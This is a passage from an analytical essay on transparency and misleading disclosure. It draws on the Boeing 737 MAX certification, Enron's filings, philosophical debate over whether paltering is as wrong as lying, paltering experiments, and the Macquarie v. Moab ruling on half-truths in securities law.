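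The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen notes in *Transparency is Surveillance* that for much of its existence, the website Charity Navigator rated charities mainly by how little they spent on administration. This seems sensible to most donors, and Nguyen admits in a shorter article, *On "Transparency is Surveillance"*, that he relied on it for years. But a charity that spends too little on staff may do its work badly. Nguyen also cites research by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, according to which the US State Department's reports on human trafficking judged countries by how many traffickers they arrested and convicted. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, and so would be rated worse despite its success.

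Each of these numbers can be accessible, intelligible and accurate. An auditor could confirm that 50 people are on the waiting list. Readers go wrong when they treat that number as a measure of something else, such as good care, and they may not know enough about hospitals to notice the mistake. Nguyen thinks bad indicators survive for this reason, since people who know little about a field tend to choose measures that look reasonable to non-experts.

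### What Boeing told the regulator about the 737 MAX

Even expert regulators can misjudge what they review, although their technical training and power to demand answers seem to make them much better able to assess information than patients or donors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, badly misjudged the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed soon after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. Investigators suspected that a flight control program called MCAS had pushed the noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

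The FAA asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds after finding that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. This change made a relatively benign program much more aggressive.

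The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing's certification documents gave it an incomplete picture:

| Information about MCAS | What the documents gave the FAA | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| How it worked and connected with other systems | Partial descriptions in several documents | In fragments |
| How dangerous a failure would be | A summary that came too late to influence the design | In part |
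| The detailed analysis and assumptions behind that summary | Nothing, because they stayed in Boeing's internal papers | None |
| Its extension to low speeds | Nothing in the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment | None |
| The explanation for pilots | A draft manual that no longer included it | Withdrawn |

JATR concluded that the documents would not have made the FAA's technical staff aware of key details, including which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the aircraft's controls. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* likewise says that Boeing's description lacked full details of when MCAS would activate. Some FAA staff may have learned more in briefings, but JATR could not see what Boeing had told them.

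Much of the fragmentation came from the approval process. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX as an update to an older 737, so many of its documents were revisions of earlier ones. Information about MCAS also went to separate groups that had little contact with one another, so each could have understood its own part without seeing what the parts meant together.

An engineer who had collected all the pieces would still have struggled, because Boeing's documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. The process required Boeing to examine each change and whatever that change affected. MCAS took readings from a sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. The sensor was unchanged from the older aircraft and MCAS did not affect it, so Boeing had no reason to include it in the review. But the sensor could affect MCAS, and both crashes appear to have involved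 this causal link, which the review left out.

The FAA also missed a problem that did not depend on Boeing hiding anything. FAA guidance to test pilots often assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS could move the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by 0.27 degrees a second, so Boeing expected it to move only this far before the pilot responded:

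0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome a movement of that size. A pilot who took eight seconds to respond would have faced a movement twice as large. JATR found no studies that supported the FAA's figures, and several in which pilots took much longer. Unlike test pilots, airline pilots usually do not know which fault they are about to face.

The FAA had few people to notice such things. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing had about 1,500 people in the unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own staff to review, but later handed them to this unit. JATR believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would probably have revealed the danger. This is plausible, though JATR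 reached its view after two crashes had drawn attention to MCAS.

JATR recommended that the FAA reject descriptions of a system that are scattered among several documents. This would help when information is fragmented, but a reader of a single, well-organised document may not notice that it omits low speeds. JATR did not investigate whether anyone had meant to mislead the FAA. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of them who stood trial.

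### Enron's public filings

The FAA might have judged MCAS correctly if Boeing had told it more, but investors in the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, already had much of the information they needed. In his *New Yorker* article "Open Secrets" (2007), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell described Enron as a mystery rather than a puzzle, a distinction he took from the security expert Gregory Treverton. People solve a puzzle by finding a missing fact, and a mystery by making sense of the facts they already have.

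His main evidence was the work of Jonathan Weil, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition. In the summer of 2000, Weil read Enron's public filings and learned that the company counted the profits it expected from long-term contracts before receiving the money. Such profits made up $747 million of its reported gains in the second quarter of that year, and without them it would have made a loss. When Weil asked Enron's executives about this, they did not deny it, but told him how clever the people who made the estimates were.

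Weil's article prompted the investor James Chanos to read the filings and bet against Enron's shares. Chanos later told Congress that Enron was earning only about 7 per cent on its capital, which was probably less than its cost of capital. He also repeatedly read the notes about Enron's deals with partnerships run by one of its senior officers, but could not work out how the deals affected the company. Anyone could read the filings, and a few skilled readers could understand them, but even Chanos could not assess some of the most important passages and could only treat their obscurity as a warning.

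More disclosure might not have helped much. Gladwell estimated that Enron had about 3,000 special-purpose entities, which it used to raise money and move assets off its books. Summaries of 40 pages each would have filled 120,000 pages.

Gladwell's account makes Enron look more open than it was. The company did not disclose how much its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had made from the partnerships, which turned out to be at least $30 million. A jury also convicted its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, of fraud. Enron was therefore partly a puzzle too. But Weil could see that the profits were doubtful without any of the hidden facts.

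### Which experts to believe

Weil and Chanos suggest an objection to O'Neill, that ordinary people may not need to assess information because experts can do it for them. But experts disagreed about Enron. By March 2001, an ordinary investor could read in *Fortune* that its shares might be overpriced, while most Wall Street analysts were still recommending them. Investors who could not assess the accounts themselves therefore had to decide which experts to trust.

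The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). He identified five kinds of evidence that a novice can use, and the investor could have tried each of them:

| Evidence about the experts | What the investor would have found |
|---|---|
| Their arguments | Hard to follow without some knowledge of accounting |
| Agreement among other experts | Most analysts recommended the shares |
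| Qualifications and reputation | Arthur Andersen, a leading accounting firm, had approved the accounts |
| Interests and biases | Andersen earned consulting fees from Enron, many analysts' banks wanted its business, and Chanos would profit if the shares fell |
| Track record | Hard to establish without knowing how earlier predictions had turned out |

Most opinion and the best-known name both favoured Enron. But Goldman warned that agreement among experts means little unless they reached their views independently. Many analysts relied on figures from Enron that Andersen had approved, so their agreement added less than it seemed to. An investor who understood this would have been more cautious, but she could not have concluded from it that Chanos was right.

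Goldman was fairly optimistic that novices can sometimes choose well. Nguyen is more pessimistic, and agrees with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero that the problem cannot be solved on a public scale. Nguyen adds that juries tend to trust experts who seem confident. He thinks appointing a regulator does not remove the difficulty, because the public then has to decide whether to trust the regulator.

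He makes an exception for fields with what he calls a litmus test, a success that outsiders can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up. Building on a suggestion by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, he says that people who trust the bridge builders can extend that trust to the materials scientists the builders trust, and then to the physicists those scientists trust. Aviation seems to have an excellent litmus test, because crashes are hard to hide. JATR noted that US airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years. That record was a good reason to trust the FAA, but it could not reveal a fault in a new program.

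O'Neill's answer is what she calls intelligent accountability, in which institutions should explain their work to independent people with "sufficient time and experience to assess the evidence", who then report on it. She accepts that the public must trust these people, since anybody who takes advice trusts the adviser. But a passenger who can't evaluate flight control software could still ask whether its reviewers had enough time, knew the subject and were free to object. For the 737 MAX, the answers would have been worrying. The FAA's office was small, some of its engineers had little experience of key parts of the aircraft, and JATR found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

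These questions are easier than the technical ones, but their answers can also mislead. The staff count of 45 is itself a performance indicator, and a larger office could have done equally poor work. The passenger would also have needed somebody to find out about the pressure, which JATR reported only after the crashes.

### When explaining a decision makes it worse

Nguyen's main argument is that demanding reasons the public can assess may damage the expertise on which the public depends. He sets it out in four steps, which in simpler terms are:

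1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the experts' real reasons.
3. Experts therefore feel pressure to give reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends most on the second step. It takes training to judge whether a climate model is sound, even if the scientists explain everything. Other reasons are hard to put into words. An experienced paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill, from its skin, its movements and the way it looks at her.

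Suppose the doctor's hospital tells her to admit babies only for reasons that an administrator can check, such as a temperature above 38°C. Nguyen describes three ways in which experts respond to such pressure. One is deception, the response that O'Neill had in mind. The doctor admits a baby because it looks ill and writes down some other reason. If the baby's temperature is 38.1°C, she can deceive the administrator without lying by recording it and letting him or her believe that it was her reason, which is paltering.

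She may instead limit herself to babies with a fever and use her own judgement only to choose among them. Or she may let the rule guide her and start looking for fevers instead of illness. Nguyen considers this last response the most damaging, because the doctor stops using the skill the hospital hired her for. The administrator would see nothing wrong, since her records would now give her real reasons.

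He supports the fourth step with histories of organisations. The US Army Corps of Engineers planned its projects for over a century by weighing many different values, and adopted cost-benefit analysis when members of Congress accused it of favouritism. Administrators at US law schools at first balanced a magazine's rankings against their other aims, but within a decade most seem to have made the rankings their main goal. These organisations were all trying to improve a number, so they are better evidence against crude indicators than against asking experts to explain themselves. Congress's worry was also reasonable, because an engineer who cannot explain why a dam should go in one state and not another may have excellent judgement or may be favouring a friend.

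Nguyen makes a similar argument about reasons that only members of a particular community fully appreciate. A university support programme for LGBTQ+ students wanted spaces that only those students could use. Administrators understood the explanation but gave it little weight, because most of them had never experienced the harassment that made such spaces seem necessary. In O'Neill's terms, the reasons were intelligible to them but not assessable. Administrators might reply that they also had to consider the students the plan excluded, and that the programme's staff were not neutral judges of that.

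Nguyen does not want to abolish transparency, which he calls "rough medicine". It exposes corruption and bias, and he thinks it is worth the harm it does when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. He is therefore more moderate than John, who denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open.

Nguyen's argument limits O'Neill's conditions less than it may seem to, because she too criticises crude indicators and wants knowledgeable people to do the assessing. They differ most over cases in which she wants people to judge for themselves. For example, she thinks patients who consent to an operation should have information they can check. Even here, Nguyen accepts that patients are the best judges of what they want from treatment, so explaining the options in their terms does not distort the doctor's work. He takes a similar view of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders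 will reoffend, because its developers' knowledge of machine learning does not make them experts on fairness.

For technical judgements, Nguyen's argument supports the condition that independent experts, rather than everyone, should be able to assess the reasons, and that the public should be able to find out who those experts are and how they work. Experts still lose some detail when they explain themselves, even to other experts. The overseers with the best understanding may also be too close to the experts they oversee for the public to trust.

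None of this would excuse the gaps in Boeing's documents. Boeing could have explained the extension of MCAS to low speeds in a few sentences, and the FAA's engineers would have understood them without the designers' trained intuition.

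## Whether misleading with the truth is as wrong as lying

Nguyen's paediatrician palters when she lets the administrator think she admitted a baby because of its temperature, which really was 38.1°C. If the baby had no fever and she wrote down 38.1°C anyway, she would be lying. Many people feel the lie would be worse, although the administrator would be wrong about her reasons either way. Cohen and Zultan (2021), in *The Deceiving Game*, list Augustine, Aquinas and Kant among those who thought lying worse than other kinds of deception, and say that most philosophers still do.

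### The case for preferring to mislead

One argument, which the philosopher Jonathan Adler draws from Kant, is about who is responsible for the false belief:

1. The victim of a lie only has to believe what the speaker said, whereas a misled victim has to infer something the speaker did not say.
2. People are responsible for the inferences they draw.
3. The misled victim therefore shares responsibility for the false belief.
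4. A deceiver does less wrong when the victim shares responsibility.

Critics have attacked each of the premises. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler replies to the first that people also have to make inferences to understand a lie. Someone who hears "Your cake tastes good" has to work out whose cake the speaker means. Misled hearers have to infer more, but Berstler compares this to hiding a false message in a word search instead of writing it out, which makes the reader work harder but leaves the sender just as guilty.

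Webber (2013) disputes the second premise in *Liar!*, arguing that people in a conversation are obliged to assume the speaker is cooperating, so the inference is not optional. The officer on the Nile correctly worked out what Athanasius wanted to convey. His mistake was to believe it, which is the same mistake the victim of a lie makes.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul rejects the fourth premise. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, she compares two mugging victims, one who kept to safe areas and one who wandered through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet in view. The second victim was careless, but the mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer objects that a mugging victim is passive, while a misled hearer has to form the false belief. Berstler's example of Pam and Gertrude seems to answer this objection. Pam covers a dangerous building site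 with warning signs because she knows that Gertrude, who is contrary, will ignore them and get hurt. Gertrude chooses to walk in, but this does not excuse Pam, who planned it. If Pam had put up the signs to protect people, Gertrude's choice would have counted in Pam's favour. Likewise, a reader's carelessness may excuse an honest discloser, but not one who relied on the reader being careless.

A second argument is that a liar breaks an assurance as well as deceiving. In the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's version, a person gives her word that something is true when she states it, but not when she only implies it. Viebahn (2021), in *The Lying-Misleading Distinction*, also holds that liars take on a commitment that misleaders avoid. A misleader accused of lying can consistently reply that she never claimed the thing in question, though Viebahn notes that she could not consistently deny trying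 to deceive.

Implying something probably gives some assurance that it is true. Cohen and Zultan quote the philosopher Bernard Williams, who observed that people who rely on a statement nearly always rely on more than its literal content. Berstler raises a separate objection, that appealing to a special duty doesn't explain why stating something creates a duty that implying it does not. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) mention a more modest suggestion, that audiences can more easily tell what a speaker is committed to when she says it outright. That would explain why people hold liars to account more often, but it wouldn't show that liars behave worse.

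Berstler still thinks lying is worse, because it is unfair to everyone who speaks the language. Words keep their meanings because speakers mostly state only what they believe. A liar benefits from this convention without doing her share to maintain it, like someone who eats the snacks at a department's weekly tea but never brings any. A misleader follows the convention, because nothing in the language links her words to what she implies by them.

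This unfairness is a small wrong. Berstler describes a case where Miranda cooks a dessert in peanut oil to murder her partner, Frank, who has a fatal peanut allergy. When he asks whether it is safe to eat, she truthfully replies, "There aren't any peanuts in it." Berstler maintains that telling him the dessert was safe would have been worse, but accepts that nobody notices the difference next to a murder. By this reasoning, a company that hides a serious danger behind true statements does only slightly less wrong than one that lies about it.

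Webber defends the traditional view that lying is worse than misleading by comparing how much trust deceivers lose when they are caught. If you catch someone misleading you, you can no longer trust what they imply, but you can still trust their direct answers. If you catch them lying, you can trust neither. Webber's example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former British home secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times. Howard was obviously avoiding the answer, but his refusal to lie may have made his direct statements more credible.

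Berstler replies that one person's loss of credibility hardly matters in a large society, unless that person was the only witness to something important or has highly specialised knowledge. Institutions that report on their own products are often in that position, so Webber's argument may be stronger for them than for individuals.

### Saul's dying woman

Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that misleading is no better than lying, except in special contexts. In her best-known example, which Viebahn recounts, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he was killed soon afterwards. The doctor could lie by saying, "He's fine," or mislead the woman by saying, "I saw him yesterday and he was fine."

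Many people think the second answer is better, even though either answer would leave the woman with the same false belief and the doctor would give either one out of kindness. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Saul's explanation is that people confuse their judgement of the act with their judgement of the person. A doctor who searches for true words at a deathbed may be showing how much honesty matters to her. We can admire her for that without thinking she treated the woman any better.

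The same choice can also reflect badly on a speaker. A salesman may choose true words only to have a defence if a customer complains. In *Lying and Misleading in Context*, Leth (2022) suspects that the distinction mainly serves people who want to deceive without lying.

Saul allows exceptions. Maitra (2013), in *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, gives the witness box as one place where misleading may really be better than lying. One reason might be that a lawyer can follow up a witness's evasive answer, which a dying woman is unlikely to do.

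### Rees's case for lying instead

Rees (2014), in *Better lie!*, goes further than Saul and argues that misleading is generally worse than lying. A liar needs the hearer only to understand and accept a statement, while a misleader also needs the hearer to work out, in good faith, what a cooperative speaker must mean. Rees concludes that the misleader exploits a greater trust and abuses people's willingness to meet their obligations to others. Someone who is going to deceive "had better lie" unless there is a compelling moral reason to mislead. In Adler's argument, the hearer's extra work is an excuse for the misleader, but Rees thinks it makes the offence worse.

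Berstler answers that the victim of a lie also relies on the speaker's cooperation. He may not need to assume it to understand the words, but he believes them partly because he thinks the speaker is trying to help. The liar and the misleader therefore exploit the same mistaken belief.

Cohen and Zultan tested whether people trust statements more than implications. In their game, an investor decided how much of 100 points to put into a risky project, and a consultant earned whatever the investor put in. The consultant saw three balls, always including at least one blue and one orange. Two blue balls meant the project would probably succeed. Some consultants could report seeing either two blue balls or two orange ones, so they could deceive only by lying. Others could say only "I saw blue" or "I saw orange", both of which were always true, though "I saw blue" suggested that most of the balls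 were blue.

In the first of two experiments, 65 per cent of consultants with bad news deceived the investor when they had to lie to do it, and 51 per cent did so when they could use the truth. Hearing the favourable message instead of the unfavourable one raised investments by 31 points in the lying group and 39 points in the truth group. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and in the second experiment the two groups behaved almost identically. In all, 307 people took part.

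These results count against the idea that a liar betrays more trust, but they don't support Rees either, since investors did not clearly put more trust in implications. The investors also knew that the consultants gained from every point invested, so a patient with no reason to suspect her doctor may trust differently.

### How palterers and their targets judge paltering

People who deceive with true statements tend to judge themselves more kindly than their targets do. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, examined this in two pilot studies and six experiments about negotiation. In the first pilot study, 100 people learned the difference between paltering, lying and failing to correct a false belief, and on average classified 7.9 out of nine examples correctly. In the second, 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School reported their own behaviour:

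| | Paltering | Lying | Not correcting a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this in some or most negotiations | 52% | 21% | 57% |
| Thought they were being honest when they did | 32% | 5% | 23% |

In the first experiment, researchers asked 550 people to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the problems or deny them, while others could admit them or palter by saying that the car had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Of those who could palter, 71 per cent did so, while only 55 per cent of those who could lie did, even though the researchers had given liars an 80 per cent chance of making the sale and palterers only 60 per cent.

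Cohen and Zultan found no such reluctance to lie. Their consultants may have felt that saying "I saw blue" was hardly better than lying because it gave the investor no information, whereas the car seller's remark gave some evidence about the car.

In the second experiment, 80 students each tried to sell land to a research assistant posing as a buyer. The buyer was secretly a commercial developer, the type of buyer to whom the land was worth most. When sellers asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth and some lied. Others paltered by emphasising that they had only developed residential property before. Sellers would accept an average of $53.6 million from honest buyers, $46.5 million from palterers and $45.2 million from liars. They trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth. Their willingness to negotiate with the buyer again then fell by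 about 2.1 points on a seven-point scale, whether the buyer had paltered or lied.

The third experiment described a similar sale to 155 people online. On a scale where 7 was extremely unethical, they rated the palter 4.3, the lie 4.6 and the honest answer 3.2. Rogers and colleagues found no significant difference between the palter and the lie in either the second or the third experiment. This does not prove that people see them as equally bad, especially in the second, which had only 80 sellers across three groups.

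Palterers judged their own conduct less harshly than their targets did. In the fourth pair of experiments, people who imagined paltering about a car rated their own ethics 3.4 out of 7, while people who imagined being the buyer gave them 2.5. The gap was wider when 98 pairs negotiated over land online. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty 5.0, and the sellers rated it 2.8. Of the buyers told to be honest, 20 per cent paltered.

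Paltering did not clearly increase buyers' profits in those negotiations. Among pairs who reached a deal, buyers told to palter made 16 per cent more profit than buyers told to be honest. But 15 per cent of the paltering group's negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The extra profit disappeared when the researchers included these failed negotiations.

The last experiment, with 255 people, compared sellers who paltered in answer to a direct question with sellers who volunteered the palter. People who imagined themselves as the seller rated their own ethics 2.7 when they were answering a question and 3.4 when they volunteered the palter.

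All the evidence on reputation comes from experiments in which the researchers revealed the deception. Rogers and colleagues did not measure how often targets discover a palter in ordinary life. If targets discover palters less often than lies, a palterer may keep both the profit and a good reputation.

### Who collected the data

One of the co-authors was Francesca Gino, who Harvard concluded had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Her co-authors have since set up a project, Many Co-Authors, to record who handled the data in their joint work. According to its *Paper #49*, Todd Rogers, Michael Norton and Maurice Schweitzer all say Gino was involved in collecting data for the survey of managers, but not for any of the other seven studies. Her fourth co-author on the paper, Richard Zeckhauser, said he did not know whether she was involved in collecting data for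 any of the eight. Rogers has posted the survey's raw data online.

This is a reason to treat the survey's figures on how often managers palter with more caution than the rest, though it does not show that anything is wrong with the survey. If the three co-authors are right, the experiments on how people judge palterers did not depend on data from Gino.

FORRT's *Artful paltering*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one independent attempt to repeat the research, from a 2023 collection of student projects by Boyce and colleagues. It again found that people judged palterers and liars equally unethical. The catalogue lists no replication of the findings on profit or on how palterers see themselves.

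### When the speaker is an institution

Institutions have fewer excuses for misleading than the people in these examples. Webber thinks misleading is more tolerable than lying partly because a suspicious listener can ask a simple question, as Paxman did, or ask whether there are other relevant facts. A resident reading the water company's report on lead cannot do either. The report's writers may also feel less guilty because nobody has asked them anything, just as the car sellers felt less guilty when they volunteered a palter.

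The water company also has months and several drafts in which to choose its words, while the doctor at the bedside has a few seconds. If it can check that every sentence is true, it can also check what readers will conclude. It also has many readers. Suppose that 20,000 households read the report and one in ten misunderstands it. The company cannot know which 2,000 they will be, but it can be practically certain that there will be many. Blaming the readers is therefore less convincing than it would be if one inattentive person had misheard a remark.

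The hardest cases are those where nobody means to deceive. Suppose a chemist at the company drafts a plain warning about lead in Mill Lane. A lawyer replaces it with a technical phrase because it is more exact. An editor moves the phrase to an appendix to shorten the summary, and a director approves the report after asking only whether everything in it is true. Many residents will think the water is safe, although none of these four people wants them to.

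Adler, Saul and Rees all have deliberate deceivers in mind, so their arguments do not settle who is to blame here. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, complains that the debate has overlooked dishonesty, a wrong that people can commit without lying. But the four employees may not have been dishonest either.

Negligence is a better basis for blame. A person is negligent if they don't take reasonable care to avoid a harm they could have foreseen. A driver who changes lanes without looking is to blame for hitting a cyclist, even though he never meant to. Similarly, a company is to blame for a misleading report if it could have foreseen a serious misunderstanding and easily prevented it. The water company could have shown the draft to ten residents and asked whether the water in Mill Lane was safe. If seven had said yes, it would have known the report was misleading. Publishing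 it unchanged would then have been worse than negligent, because the company would have knowingly caused a false belief.

The director is probably most at fault within the company, because only the director had the job of judging the whole report. If nobody had that job, the blame falls on whoever made each employee responsible for only part of it.

One objection is that some readers will misunderstand almost anything, and that every misunderstanding looks foreseeable afterwards. Companies afraid of being blamed for all of them might bury the important facts under qualifications, much as the US Supreme Court feared in *TSC*. A reasonable standard would ask what an ordinary member of the intended audience would conclude. The company would have to correct the mistakes its ten test readers made, but would not have to anticipate every possible one.

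## How courts and regulators define a misleading disclosure

Courts need a more exact rule for liability than whether a company could have foreseen a serious misunderstanding, though that may be a fair basis for blame. US securities law punishes companies for telling investors half-truths, but often not for staying silent.

### Macquarie's silence about fuel oil

Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a subsidiary that stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, a by-product of refining that typically contains close to 3 per cent sulphur. In 2016, the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5 per cent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil had declined. Its share price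 fell 41 per cent.

Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie. A regulation called Item 303 requires companies to disclose, in public SEC filings, "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their sales or income. Moab argued that Macquarie had violated Item 303 and that its silence was therefore fraud under another regulation, Rule 10b-5(b).

Rule 10b-5(b) forbids "any untrue statement of a material fact". It also forbids leaving out a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading, "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made". In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the ban on omissions covers half-truths but not pure omissions, in which the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning.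 A child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he says nothing.

The Court relied mainly on the words "statements made" in Rule 10b-5(b). A judge has to identify a statement before asking which further facts were needed to keep it from being misleading. The Court also compared the rule with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the documents companies file when they offer shares to the public. Section 11(a) expressly makes companies liable for omitting a fact "required to be stated therein", and Rule 10b-5(b) has no such words.

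Moab and the US government replied that investors know what companies have to report, so if a filing mentions no threat to sales, investors will conclude that the company knows of none. The Court answered that accepting this argument would delete the words "statements made" from a rule against fraud and turn it into a rule about disclosure.

Moab's argument is persuasive as an account of how people read silence, and the Court did not rule out that silence can deceive investors. It said only that a duty to disclose does not automatically make silence misleading under this rule.

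The Supreme Court also left open whether Macquarie had told any half-truths, and sent the case back to the lower courts. Investors can still sue if a company's violation of Item 303 makes its statements misleading, and the SEC can still enforce Item 303 directly.

### Whether companies should have a right to silence

The law professor Donald Langevoort thinks the courts have made it too safe to stay silent. *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (Langevoort, 2025) starts with an example from the Court's own opinion. A man selling land tells a buyer that two new roads may be built nearby, but not that a third might cut the property in half. This is a half-truth because the buyer will assume the seller has mentioned every possible new road.

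Suppose a company's report under Item 303 describes two important threats to its business and omits a third. Langevoort sees no real difference between this and the land sale. Investors make the same assumption as the land buyer, and the missing threat was probably harder for them to discover than the third road was for him. Langevoort would therefore treat the whole Item 303 section as the statement that the omission makes misleading. He worries that companies will persuade judges that an omission is misleading only if it concerns the same subject as something the company said. A company could then write at length about wages and interest rates and safely say nothing about fuel oil.

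Langevoort's argument covers only facts that the SEC requires companies to disclose, so it would not turn every omission from an annual report into a half-truth. Investors would still have to prove that the omitted fact was important and that the company had a guilty state of mind (scienter). He also concedes that a company would deceive nobody if it openly refused to provide the information, since investors would know that something was missing.

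Langevoort also rejects the Court's comparison with Section 11(a). The SEC wrote Rule 10b-5 in a hurry by adapting an existing ban on fraud, decades before Item 303 existed. The rule's lack of similar wording is therefore poor evidence that the SEC meant to protect companies that ignore such requirements. He is not reassured that the SEC can still act, because its heavier penalties generally require proof of fraud.

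There is a reasonable case for letting companies keep quiet. Secrecy protects inventions and other valuable knowledge, and disclosure can cause the harm it warns of. If a company announces that its largest customers are unhappy with a product, other customers may leave before it can fix the problem. Damages can also be enormous, because shareholders can sue under Rule 10b-5 as a large group without each proving that they relied on what the company said. If every omission carried that risk, companies might bury investors in trivia, as the Supreme Court feared in *TSC*.

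These reasons are most convincing when no regulation requires disclosure. When it adopted Item 303, the SEC decided that investors' need to know outweighs the company's wish for secrecy. Langevoort adds that society gained nothing from Macquarie's silence about its fuel oil business. He suggests that the SEC could close the gap by making executives certify that, as far as they know, their reports omit no important fact that the regulations require them to disclose. An executive who knowingly left one out would then have made a false statement.

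Courts also disagree about half-truths when a company has clearly made a statement. In its annual report of February 2017, Facebook warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business. Investors later sued, arguing that Facebook had misled them by describing such access as only a possibility when it already knew of a breach involving the British firm Cambridge Analytica. A federal appeals court sided with the investors, two to one. The dissenting judge thought no reasonable investor would read a warning about the future as a promise that nothing had gone wrong so far. The Supreme Court heard the case in November 2024 but dismissed it without deciding who was right.

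### Whether banning half-truths leads to silence

A company banned from telling half-truths might disclose everything or say nothing. *On the Disclosure of Half-Truths and the Duty to Update* (Dye and Beyer, 2022) uses a mathematical model to work out which is more likely. As described in *When It Comes to Half-Truths, No News Is Bad News* (Kinni, 2023), an article from Stanford's business school, the model has a manager who holds two pieces of information that affect the company's value and wants investors to value the company as highly as possible. The manager can disclose both pieces, one or neither if the law allows half-truths, but only both or neither if the law bans them.

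Dye and Beyer found that managers disclose a wider range of information under a ban, and that investors become more suspicious of silence. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A company has a small customer worth £4 million and a large one worth £16 million. Each is equally likely to stay or leave, and for each there is a 50 per cent chance that the company has found out which. Investors know all this, and value the company at what they expect the two customers to be worth. Under a ban, a company that reports on one customer must also report anything it knows about the other. This changes what three kinds of company do:

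| What the company knows | If half-truths are legal | Under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| The large customer is staying and the small one is leaving | Reports only on the large one | Reports on both |
| The small customer is leaving; it knows nothing about the large one | Says nothing | Reports on the small one |
| The small customer is staying and the large one is leaving | Reports only on the small one | Says nothing |

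Without a ban, the company that knows only that its small customer is leaving can't prove that it has nothing else to hide. If it reported the loss, investors would suspect that it was also losing the large customer and would value it at £5.3 million. They value it at £6.7 million if it says nothing, so it keeps quiet. Under a ban, investors who hear only about the small customer know that the company has no news of the large one. They value it at £8 million, compared with £6 million if it says nothing, so it reports the loss.

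A ban can also lead a company to say nothing, as the bottom row shows. The whole truth would reveal that this company is worth £4 million, so it stays silent and gets £6 million. Overall, though, investors learn an average of ten facts from every 16 companies under the ban, compared with eight without it.

The gain from the ban depends on investors being suspicious of silence. If they assumed that any customer the company did not mention was of average value, they would learn eight facts with or without the ban. Many receivers in the experiments by Jin and colleagues were not suspicious enough, so a real ban might achieve less than the model predicts. According to Kinni, Beyer is reluctant to base policy on the model, partly because real investors may not be rational even on average.

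The model is still a counterexample to the claim that a ban must lead to more silence. Dye and Beyer also conclude that managers disclose more under a broad definition of half-truths than under a narrow one. Investors may therefore learn less if judges adopt the narrow reading of *Macquarie* that Langevoort fears. Under a duty to update earlier disclosures, managers in the model disclosed as much at first as they would have without the duty, and more later.

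### How the UK's statistics watchdog defined "misleading"

When politicians misuse figures, the Office for Statistics Regulation usually responds with a private or public letter. It therefore does not need a definition strict enough to decide who owes damages, but it must explain why it objects to a statement in which every number is correct.

Staff at the Office for Statistics Regulation met Jennifer Saul several times in 2019 to discuss the problem, and she wrote the foreword to the resulting paper, *Misleadingness* (2020). *Misleadingness* considers three approaches and finds faults in each.

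One approach was to judge a statement by its importance and by whether the speaker meant to mislead. A justice minister who got a growth figure wrong in a television interview would probably escape criticism, while one who left crucial facts out of a prepared speech about the courts would not. But the regulator would have to guess at intentions from circumstances such as how often the minister repeated the claim.

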